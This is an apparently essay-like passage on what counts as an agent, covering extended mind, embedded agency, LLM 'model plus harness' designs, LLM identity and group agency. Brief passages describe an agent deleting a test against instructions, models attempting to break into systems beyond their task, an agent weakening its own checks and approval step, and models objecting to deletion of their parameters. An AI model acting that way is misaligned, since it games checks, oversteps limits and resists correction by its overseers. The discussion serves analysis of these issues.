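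Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pressed the main objection, that a process can depend on something without including it. A runner depends on the air in the park, but that air is not part of her. Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument rests on the notebook's role and not just on Otto's dependence on it. Critics doubt that the notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, because Otto has to look at his notebook and Inga doesn't have to look at her brain.

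In reinforcement learning, the question is where the interface between agent and environment lies. If the notebook is inside the agent, writing in it updates the agent's internal state. If it is outside, writing is an action and reading provides an observation. Otto goes to the same street either way, but a prankster who changes the address alters Otto under the first description and his surroundings under the second.

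Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, leave the agent-environment interface unchanged and ask how much memory an agent can save by relying on its environment. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a particular other observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds down the corner of a page when she stops reading, so whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before.

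They prove that if a history H contains an artifact, we can remove at least one observation from it and lose nothing that helps to predict the next one:

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here H′ is the shortened history, Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. The theorem requires certainty, so footprints in the snow wouldn't count as an artifact if somebody else might have made them.

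*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* compares agents of the same design but different capacities to decide when an agent has moved some of its memory into the environment. Capacity is proportional to the number of adjustable parameters. In a talk with the same title, Martin (2026) gives a tighter definition with two conditions: the agent must do at least as well with artifacts as some larger agent does without them, and every agent of the same size or smaller must do worse without artifacts.

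In the experiments, the agent had to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. It saw the pattern of black and white pixels on the squares around it. Each time it reached the goal, it earned a reward of 1 and went back to the start. The experiments compared a bare floor with floors that had various markings. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for a simple form of Q-learning with different numbers of weights per action.

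| Markings on the floor | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path of a random walk | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Nobody rewarded the agents for using markings on the floor. Yet an agent with 16 weights earned about as much with the shortest path drawn on the floor as an agent with 400 weights did on a bare floor. Even the path of a random walk helped most of the agents. It couldn't have led them to the goal, so they were probably using it as a landmark.

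It is less clear that all of this is memory. The designers drew the paths in the second and third rows, so those agents were reading something they had never written, which is closer to following a signpost than to consulting a notebook. In this design each weight also handles one pixel, so agents with fewer weights saw a smaller patch of floor. Some of the benefit may come from having something useful in a narrow view. (DQN, which saw the full image at every size, also earned more on average with the shortest path, although some of the differences were tiny.)

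The fading trail is the best parallel to Otto's notebook because the agent leaves it behind as it moves, but the evidence from it is weaker. Of the agents with a trail, only the one with 256 weights clearly passed the test, by beating the bare-floor agent with 400 weights. That larger agent did worse than the bare-floor agent with 256 weights, so its poor result explains part of the gap.

Martin explains the reasoning behind the test in his slides. Reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or its environment. If an agent reaches the goal with less capacity of its own, the environment must have supplied the rest. The weak point is the assumption that the amount is fixed, because markings could also make the problem easier and so reduce the total capacity needed.

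Adams and Aizawa could accept all of these results. The results show that an agent can depend on its surroundings for something it would otherwise have to store, but the trail is still on the environment's side of the interface. The dependence is what matters to an engineer, because an agent that tests well on a marked floor may fail on a clean one with the same code.

### An agent inside its world

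A prankster can change Otto's notebook because it is a physical object, and everything inside a robot is physical too. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he affects only through the controller and sees only on the screen. Nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can think about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

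They treat AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, as the mathematical version of Alexei. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program could carry out AIXI's calculations, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI. It might predict what its camera would show after a forklift hit its computer, but not that it would stop choosing actions.

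Copies of an agent cause a different problem. Suppose two identical robots share a power supply, and each can draw its fair share or take extra. If both draw their fair share, each gets 4 units of charge. If both take extra, the supply becomes less efficient and each gets 3. If only one takes extra, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. A robot that treats its twin as part of the environment will take extra, because this is better whatever the twin does. But the robots run the same program on the same observations, so both will take extra and each will get 3. If each robot regards itself as choosing for both, each will draw its fair share and get 4. Demski and Garrabrant note that the choice that looks right depends on where an agent draws the boundary around itself, and that such problems are contentious.

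Even a single agent can choose badly if it knows its own program. In one of their examples, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of statements like "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. An agent following this seemingly safe rule will take the $5 if it searches for long enough.

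Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it, take the 5 and get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent wouldn't take the 10. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then we can prove the statement itself, so P has a proof.

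Alexei can say what would happen if he pressed a different button, because for him the game is a function with an output for every button he might press. Emmy is inside the world and has no such function. Once she can work out what she will do, it is hard to say what would have happened if she had done something else.

An agent like Emmy also can't hold an exact model of her world. *Embedded World-Models*, which Demski and Garrabrant wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that such a model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the whole agent. They add that a small agent might still have a true theory of its world. It might know the laws of physics and how the world began, which could fit into a short description, but be able to work out only a few of the consequences.

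Sometimes no prediction can be right, whatever the agent's size. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. One solution is to make random predictions in cases like this. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle, and it avoids contradictions by answering at random when necessary. Agents with access to one can reason about each other as ordinary parts of the world, but they still need unlimited computing power.

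Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a more direct repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, this version fails to learn a world that only sends each action back to it. The agent might never choose those sequences, so the repair could still work in practice. They also show that rescaling the agent's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic world. Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a theory of embedded agents on them.

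### When the environment runs the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, change the definition of the agent instead, in two stages. In the first stage, a separate machine still runs the agent's program, but the environment can rewrite that program. At each step the program proposes its own successor, and the environment decides what the successor will be. A message to the agent is then one way of changing its program, so observations need no separate channel.

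If an environment can detect which program an agent runs, no agent can do well in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1.

In the second stage the environment also runs the program, as the physical world runs a robot's computer. Actions and observations drop out of the mathematics, and all that remains is a sequence of programs π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The value of the sequence so far is

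V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum is over every program πₜ that might come next. The function ρ gives the probability that the environment will turn the earlier programs into πₜ. The utility u scores the sequence up to that point, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value, among those short enough for the programmers to write.

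A small example shows the difference this makes. A delivery robot's fast program earns a reward of 1 at each step, but other machines in the building have a 0.2 chance of wiping it after each step. A cautious program earns only 0.8 because it spends time protecting itself, but its chance of being wiped is 0.05. A wiped program earns nothing from then on. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and these weights add up to 1.

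| Program | If nothing can wipe it | If the environment can wipe it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.36 |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.08 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.55 |

A designer who assumed the program would stay intact would install the fast one. In the traditional framework, an agent's plans don't account for changes to its memory or computer, and Orseau and Ring warn that such an agent may take serious risks.

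The paper's example is a patch of cells in the Game of Life containing a pattern called its heart. The utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving shapes called gliders can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch has to avoid them or fend them off. After the first few steps, the boundary between the patch and its surroundings "may quickly blur or disappear", and the heart may drift to other cells. From then on, πₜ represents whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates. The formalism therefore doesn't determine the agent's boundary, and somebody still has to write a utility function that picks out the heart.

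The formula also doesn't specify who is choosing. Once the program is running, all of its actions are actions of the environment. Orseau and Ring say that only the programmers who write π₁ make a genuine choice, but point out that these programmers are part of the environment too.

Critics have mainly complained that the framework contains too little. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that it gives no method for calculating ρ, and Orseau and Ring themselves admit that we know very little about ρ. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant object that the framework evaluates an agent from the viewpoint of a designer outside the world, whereas Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, has to work out how to think from inside it.

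Agents that can rewrite themselves bring further difficulties. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents in this framework that treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that naively trusts those versions can put off an important task forever, because each day it can reason that tomorrow's version will do it.

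### What a fixed policy hides

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that nothing in the environment rewrites the agent's policy. The assumption excludes a technician who replaces the policy, but it allows learning, because a policy defined over whole histories can already respond to past experience. For many products the assumption is harmless. A robot vacuum cleaner runs the same program every time somebody switches it on, so its designers can treat the program as the agent and the furniture as the environment.

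Picturing the finished system as a fixed rule can mislead people who design more capable systems. They may think of its release as the moment they hand over control, and so believe they must either solve every technical and philosophical problem beforehand or release something they don't trust. They may overlook designs that people could keep correcting after release.

They may also put most of their effort into the decision rule and too little into the sensors, motors and computer that carry it out. The system can make the same mistake about itself. If a robot models its movements as an exact function of its commands, it can't represent a fault such as a worn wheel that turns less than it should, so it may conclude that the floor has become slippery. Such a robot would also find it hard to make sense of a technician who opened its casing to change how it decides.

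Programs that infer what people want from what they do usually assume that those wants stay constant, which leads to bad predictions. For example, a household assistant would plan a girl's sixteenth birthday badly if it relied on what she liked when she was six.

These warnings about habits of thought don't show how often designers go wrong. The assumption of a fixed policy is also hard to drop. We could let some observations modify the policy, but if the environment can change any part of it, many standard guarantees no longer hold, as Orseau and Ring's environment that singles out one program illustrates. A reasonable compromise is to assume a fixed policy only for as long as the policy doesn't change. That might be years for the vacuum cleaner, but it is only about two hours for the code-completion tool, which gets new parameters that often, so a test of today's policy may not apply to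 tomorrow's.

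## What is the agent when the policy is a language model?

The software around a language model, which engineers call the harness, supplies the model's context, tools, memory and action loop. In many products, the harness changes more often than the model does. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) notes that popular coding products release new harness versions more than twice a day. If a new release behaves differently while the model stays the same, it isn't obvious whether the customer has a new agent.

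### From tokens to actions

A language model is the wrong type of function to be an agent on its own. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token, not for each action. If a model produces the words "delete the file", another program still has to read them and delete the file.

At each step, the harness starts by selecting a context C(h) from the history h. The context might contain the user's request, a list of tools and the latest error message. The model then generates a text y one token at a time, so the probability of the whole text is a product:

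P(y | C(h)) = p(y₁ | C(h)) · p(y₂ | C(h), y₁) · p(y₃ | C(h), y₁, y₂) · …

Finally, the harness parses the text and carries out whatever action it finds there. Several texts can lead to the same action, so we add up their probabilities:

λ(a | h) = Σ P(y | C(h)), over all texts y that the harness parses as action a

This λ has the same form as any other agent function. It depends on the model through P, and on the harness through the context rule and the parser. If the harness also stores something random, such as a summary the model wrote earlier, we have to average over its possible values. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the harness code and the weights together make up the agent program.

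*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines a harness in much the same way, as three procedures. One builds the context, one executes the action and updates the stored state, and one decides when to stop. The paper defines the agent as the pair of model and harness.

### One model, two agents

Suppose a user tells a coding product, "Make all the tests pass, but don't change the tests." The product runs the tests and finds that a function called average() crashes on an empty list. It then opens the file containing the failing test. After these two actions, it has to choose a third.

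We can install the same model in two harnesses. The first sends the model the full history. The second sends a standard instruction to get the tests to pass, followed by only the two latest observations, so the user's message is no longer in the context. The model's probabilities might be as follows.

| What the model writes | Resulting action | Full history | Latest two observations |
|---|---|---|---|
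| A command that inserts a check for empty lists | Fix the function | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A command that retypes the function with the same check | Fix the function | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| A command that deletes the failing test | Delete the test | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Text that the harness can't parse | None | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first two commands leave identical code, so they count as one action. The first harness therefore fixes the function with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.60. The two products have the same weights but act differently after this history, so they have different agent functions.

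Now suppose another user had written, "That test is out of date, so delete it," and the first two steps had gone the same way. In the second harness, the context is identical for both users, so the probability of each action is too. A better model wouldn't solve this, because with any model, the chance of obeying the first user on this step and the chance of obeying the second can't add up to more than 1. The engineer has to change the context rule, for example by always including the user's request.

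The parser can matter as much as the context. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model had to search for a tool and then run it through a separate command. It often found the right tool but tried to call it directly by name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 attempts at a set of medical calculations. The model reached about the same score as before but used three times as many tokens.

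### "Agent = model + harness"

Engineers sum up this arrangement as "agent = model + harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) credits Vivek Trivedy with popularizing the formula in a series of posts for the software company LangChain in early 2026. The term "harness engineering" came into use that February, when the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used it in passing and Trivedy then defined it. By October the formula was in a textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

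The formula doesn't specify exactly where the harness ends. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as everything except the model, but lists the choice of model among the harness's components. If we took that list literally, we couldn't vary the model while holding the harness fixed. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) excludes the model's weights and the target environment, such as the code that a coding agent edits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the line between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance.

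*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent does from how engineers build one. An agent pursues a goal in a closed loop: it perceives, keeps track of the task, decides, acts and adjusts to the results. A chess program or an animal could fit that description. Engineers build an agent based on a language model by combining the model with a harness that has six parts.

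*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a test instead of a list of parts. A system is an agent harness if and only if it has all four of the following while a task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change an environment; active management of the context; and at least one control that works whatever the model outputs, such as a limit on the number of steps. The table compares the two accounts.

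| Part in Guo and colleagues' account | In the coding task | Closest of Macedo's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns the test results into text | Tools |
| Context manager | Keeps or drops the user's message | Context management |
| Control loop | Calls the model again after each command | Loop |
| Action interface | Runs the command that edits the function | Tools |
| State and artifact store | Saves the history and the edited files | None of its own |
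| Verification and governance | Reruns the tests before accepting that the task is finished | Independent control |

Guo and colleagues' list helps an engineer find which part failed, while Macedo's test helps decide whether a product belongs in the category. The test excludes autocomplete that suggests the rest of a line of code, because it has no loop and changes nothing until the programmer accepts the suggestion. It also excludes a program that always retrieves a document, generates a summary and formats it, because no observation can alter the order of the steps.

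### Agency or reliability?

In Macedo's definition, a harness turns a model into an agent, so we can ask whether a system that lacked one of the four conditions would be an unreliable agent or not an agent at all.

Without a loop, the model answers once and stops. Macedo calls this kind of system a generator. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) treats a single call as a degenerate case of an agent. The mapping definition also allows it, since a function can list just one action. But such a system can't detect that its edit failed and try something else. Acting over several steps requires a loop of action and observation, although the harness doesn't have to run it. A programmer can run the same loop by pasting the model's commands into a terminal and pasting the error messages back.

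Macedo's second condition requires tools that change the environment, so a chatbot that only gives advice fails it. Yet a general who gives orders by telephone is clearly acting. If we count the user as part of the environment, the chatbot's text is an action and the user's reply is an observation. An agent seems to need some way to affect its environment, but this doesn't have to be access to files or a terminal.

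The third condition looks the least necessary. Macedo requires the harness to select context by its content, so cutting the history when it gets too long isn't enough. mini-SWE-agent, a harness with about 100 lines of code, sends the model the entire history at every step and stops when the history no longer fits. By a strict reading of the test, it isn't an agent harness. But when Liu and Han compared it with Claude Code, a much larger commercial product, on several hundred software repairs, the average difference across four models was only 0.2 percentage points. If Claude Code with a model inside is an agent, mini-SWE-agent with the same model probably is too.

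Context management matters more when tasks are long. Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. When the harness summarised older history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 44 per cent of a set of hospital administration tasks in a web browser. Without summaries, the history outgrew the space available in 67 of 72 attempts, and the score fell by 39 points. The mechanism affected the agent's reliability by determining how long it could keep going.

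The fourth condition also concerns reliability. Macedo says that without independent controls, a system acts but nobody can tell whether it did what it reports. Macedo therefore already grants that such a system acts. An employee whose work nobody checks is likewise still an agent. Macedo can reply that "harness" implies control, which is a fair point about the word but doesn't make control part of agency.

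### Changing one half at a time

If an agent is a pair, we can measure how much its results depend on each part. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. The team ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that check each repair. The minimal harness had no context compression, retries or checks. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one also checked every step and could return to an earlier saved state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

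| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness while keeping the same model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within the same harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5 points. Each model came first in one harness, so a ranking based on any one harness would mislead a buyer who planned to use another. However, Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and designed the harnesses to differ. Both choices make the harness look more important.

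Liu and Han used harnesses that people already use, and models that differed much more in ability. They also repeated runs without changing anything to see how much scores vary by chance. The next table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified each model solved in the first run, for three of their seven models.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
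| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36 | 37 | 38 |

With Claude Code as the fixed harness, changing the model raised the result from 11 tasks to 36. With the model fixed, changing the harness changed the result by at most 6 tasks. Across all seven models, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of about 13 per cent of these tasks, and so did rerunning the same model with the same harness. With only 45 tasks, though, the experiment would miss a difference of a dozen percentage points about half the time.

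Some pairs did behave differently. On the larger set of repairs, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with the model Qwen3.8-27B. The gap was associated with replies that hit the length limit, which OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, to estimate how much each source contributed to the variation in scores. The model accounted for 58 per cent, the harness for 12 per cent, and particular pairings of model and harness for another 12 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent was variation between repeated runs. All five were fairly small models with downloadable weights. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three stronger models on 36 AI research tasks and found the same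 ranking in all three harness settings. The harness setting mainly affected how consistent the results were.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the share due to the harness depends on which models and harnesses the experimenters include. For example, adding a very weak model to Zhang and colleagues' experiment would increase the model's share without changing the other agents.

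The policy and the harness also adapt to each other. Mu and Shen (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a model to use web pages through one harness and then reversed the order in which the harness listed its observations. The best action in every situation stayed the same, but the model's success rate fell from 85.0 to 19.2 per cent. The model had learned, in part, how to read that particular harness. A comparison that puts a trained model into a new harness therefore measures how familiar the harness is as well as how good it is. Mu and Shen found that some harnesses that did badly in such a comparison overtook the original after further training.

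### Which thing is the agent?

An engineer can simply call the policy and its machinery an agent. It is harder to say what "I" refers to when a product replies, "I fixed the function." *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six possible answers: the weights, one instance, the collection of instances, a lineage of models, a character, and the whole system with its surrounding software. Most of the debate concerns four of these.

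**The weights** are easy to identify because they are the same in every conversation. But they can produce very different characters at the same time, such as a cautious accountant in one conversation and a reckless pirate in another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses this as an objection to attributing a mind to the running model, because no coherent set of beliefs and desires explains its behavior across all its conversations.

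**One running instance** could mean a copy of the model on particular computers. That fits badly with how companies run these services, since one machine can serve many conversations and successive replies in one conversation can come from different machines. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers another kind of instance. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, on the Simons Foundation's website, he says we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and compares their situation to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have separate memories for work and home.

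This answer matches the way users speak, because the thing that remembers your question is the thing that answers it. Its implications are less clear when a service switches models mid-conversation. The conversation and its memory continue, so an entity tied to them could continue too. *This Is So Claude!* describes a different version of the view, in which continuity depends on processing inside one model. The switch would then end one virtual instance and start another, even if the user noticed nothing. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on such mechanics and says too little about what the interaction is like.

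**The character** is the person-like figure that the model presents, such as a patient assistant. A user can sometimes trick a model into dropping its usual character within a single conversation, and *Where is the Mind?* suggests that tracking characters would give us an agent that behaves more consistently. Researchers can look for characters inside the network, because some patterns of internal activity are associated with traits such as flattery. We could count a character as a separate agent in each conversation, or as one agent across all the conversations in which the same model presents it. *This Is So Claude!* points out that both options need characters with fairly sharp and stable boundaries.

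Jonathan Birch argues that characters exist only in the user's mind, because several models may take turns producing one character's replies. Keeling and Street (2026), by contrast, argue that characters could be continuous entities with beliefs and intentions. Birch's argument is strongest against the view that a character is tied to one set of weights. It doesn't obviously defeat the view that a character is a pattern that different machines can continue, but defenders of that view have to explain what makes the pattern more than a convincing imitation.

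**The whole system** includes the model, the harness and whatever they have stored. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes a language-model agent roughly as a prompt that defines the agent, further context, and outside software that acts on the text. Of the four candidates, only the whole system has an agent function over actions in the world. The drawback is that it may contain parts that nobody would call "I", such as a program that counts tokens.

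We can't settle what the agent is by asking the model, because its answers reflect the idea of itself it has taken up, whether or not that idea is right. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models different ideas of what they were. In four cases out of five, a model objected to the deletion of its parameters less often when given the idea that it was a whole agent than when given the idea that it was its weights.

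### Goals and responsibility

What we count as the agent affects how we describe a failure. Suppose the product with the second harness deletes the failing test after the user has told it not to change the tests. We have little basis for calling the weights disobedient, since the same model would have done this only 1 per cent of the time with the user's message in its context. But the whole system did disobey, because it received the instruction and discarded it. The table shows how each answer treats the case.

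| If the agent is | Its goal in this case | What has to change | When the agent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Whatever the model tends to pursue across many harnesses | The training, if the tendency shows up elsewhere | When the last copy is gone |
| The conversation | To get the tests to pass, since it had lost the ban | What the conversation's memory retains | When the conversation can't resume |
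| The character | To be a helpful assistant, with a false picture of the request | Perhaps nothing about the character | When no model presents it any more |
| The whole system | To get the tests to pass by any available means | The context rule | When someone replaces enough of its parts |

None of these candidates can compensate anyone for the lost work, so in practice responsibility falls on people and companies, and the table helps to show which ones. A tendency that appears in every harness points to the model's developer, while a fault that appears in only one points to whoever built or configured that harness, who may be the user or a different company. Chalmers's "quasi" is useful here because we can use a conversation's goals to predict what it will do without treating it as deserving blame.

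Gertler and colleagues argue that attributing an action to an agent requires identifying both the model and the harness that acted. They cite an OpenAI report on an evaluation of how often its models tried to break into systems outside their assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to do this could be more than 100 times lower with the company's production harness and instructions than with its research set-up. The result applies only to that evaluation, but it shows why a statement like "this model attacks other systems" is incomplete. Conversely, if a model is safe only because a harness restrains it, the safety of the pair is little evidence of what would happen if somebody took the weights and built another harness.

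Some agents can also edit their own harness. Gertler and colleagues imagine one that changes a test so that it accepts unfinished work, then gives a new tool permission to alter files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. The weights and the conversation stay the same throughout, but the final pair of policy and harness has more power and weaker checks than the one that was tested. They therefore want a record of each configuration during a run, so that investigators can tell which one was in force when any damage happened.

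## Can a group be one agent?

A coding product can run several copies of a model at once, each with its own context and part of the job. Under the mapping definition, we can count each copy as an agent or count the whole team as one, just as we can with a court and its judges.

### Joint policies

Suppose two robots guard a warehouse. Robot 1 has a history h₁ and a set of actions A₁, and robot 2 has h₂ and A₂. Their joint policy takes both histories and gives a probability for each pair of actions:

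λ: H₁ × H₂ → Δ(A₁ × A₂)

A pair's joint policy is an ordinary agent function if we treat each pair of actions as one action and each pair of observations as one observation. The members don't have to cooperate or even know about each other, so a thermostat and a slot machine player in different cities also have a joint policy.

When the members are unconnected like this, the joint policy factorises, which means that we can write it as a product of separate policies:

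λ(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = λ₁(a₁ | h₁) · λ₂(a₂ | h₂)

This holds whenever each member acts only on its own history and makes any random choices independently of the other.

Now suppose the warehouse has two doors, and it takes both robots to stop a thief. The thief knows their routine but can't see where they are tonight, so he picks the door where he is less likely to meet them both.

| Arrangement | Chance that both robots are at the thief's door |
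|---|---|
| Both always guard the east door | 0 |
| Each tosses its own coin | ½ × ½ = ¼ |
| Both follow the same coin | ½ |
| One sees the thief and radios the other | 1 |

Separate coins can't do better than ¼, even if we weight them. With a shared coin, each robot is at the east door half the time, and both are there together half the time. Independent choices with the same odds would put both there only a quarter of the time, so the joint policy doesn't factorise into a separate policy for each robot.

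This depends on where we draw the boundary, as it did for the player who tossed a coin before every pull. If both robots observe the shared coin, the result is in both histories, and the policy factorises again. A radio message works the same way, since it becomes part of the second robot's history. In both cases, the robots coordinate because their histories have something in common. A fixed rule such as "keep right" can coordinate them without a message, but only if somebody gave them matching rules beforehand.

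So we can't tell whether a group is one agent by checking whether its joint policy factorises. Two lamps wired to the same random switch have a joint policy that doesn't factorise, and a well-run company may have one that does.

### More than acting together

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List says an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Workers on strike act together, but List says the agents are still the individual workers. A firm is different because economists explain its behavior by treating the firm itself as pursuing profit.

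List argues that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one. An obvious objection is that "the firm wants higher profits" is shorthand for what its managers or shareholders want. To answer this, List needs cases where a group's judgments differ from those of its members.

### Three judges

Such cases can arise from ordinary voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a court that must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain action (p) and the defendant did it (q).

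| | Did the contract forbid it? (p) | Did the defendant do it? (q) | Is the defendant liable? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for liability and rejects liability.

Changing the number of votes needed doesn't help. Suppose the court treats all judges alike and all statements alike, so that statements with equal support get the same result. The statements p, q and "not both p and q" have two supporters each. If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "p and q", because it has to accept either a statement or its negation. But "p and q" implies p, which it has rejected.

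List and Pettit (2002) prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem arises for any group of two or more. No rule can treat all people equally and all statements equally, handle every combination of consistent individual opinions, and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them. The Encyclopedia reports a stronger theorem by Franz Dietrich and List. Suppose a rule settles each question using only the votes on that question, and always respects a unanimous vote. For sets of questions like the court's, the only such rule that always gives complete and consistent judgments is one that lets a single person decide everything.

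A group therefore needs some other procedure, and each one has a drawback. The court could vote on p and q and derive the verdict from the results, which would make the defendant liable. It could vote only on the verdict, which would clear the defendant but leave the court without agreed reasons. It could let one judge decide. It could accept only statements that more than two-thirds of the judges support. List and Pettit show that this is enough to avoid contradictions with three questions, but this court would then decide nothing. The judges could keep talking until they agreed, though they might never agree.

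The choice of procedure is part of the court's decision machinery. The same judges with the same opinions find the defendant liable under one procedure and not liable under another, so nobody could predict the verdict from their opinions alone.

List and Pettit give another example in which the group's conclusion matches nobody's. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of them doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if they vote on the conditions and derive the decision from the results, they buy the guard.

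Groups also have to stay consistent over time. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on cutting other spending, it has to take those earlier decisions into account or revise them. To explain its September decision, we may need to mention the party's earlier commitments as well as what its members want now.

### The individualist reply

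An individualist can accept all of this and still deny that there is an extra agent. The members' votes and the procedure determine everything the group concludes, so someone who knew both could predict the result without mentioning the group's beliefs. List agrees that a group depends on its members in this way but denies that this makes the group's actions the members' actions. A group's view on one question can depend on its members' views on several others, so we can't simply infer it from what they think about that question.

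This refutes the claim that talk about groups is always shorthand, but not the individualist's more careful position. The impossibility results also apply to combining judgments from any source, so a box that combined the reports of three sensors could have the same problem, and solving it wouldn't make the box an agent.

Members can also use the procedure for their own ends. If judge 2 wants the defendant to go free, she can vote "no" on p, and the court will reject p and clear the defendant. To predict this, we need to know her aims rather than the court's. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts group agency with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

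The individualist's method gets harder to use as groups grow. We could in principle predict what a large firm will do from every employee's opinions and every internal rule, much as we could predict a chess program from its transistors. Whether the firm is an agent depends on whether we accept List's inference that something exists if we need it for explanation.

### Groups as artificial intelligence

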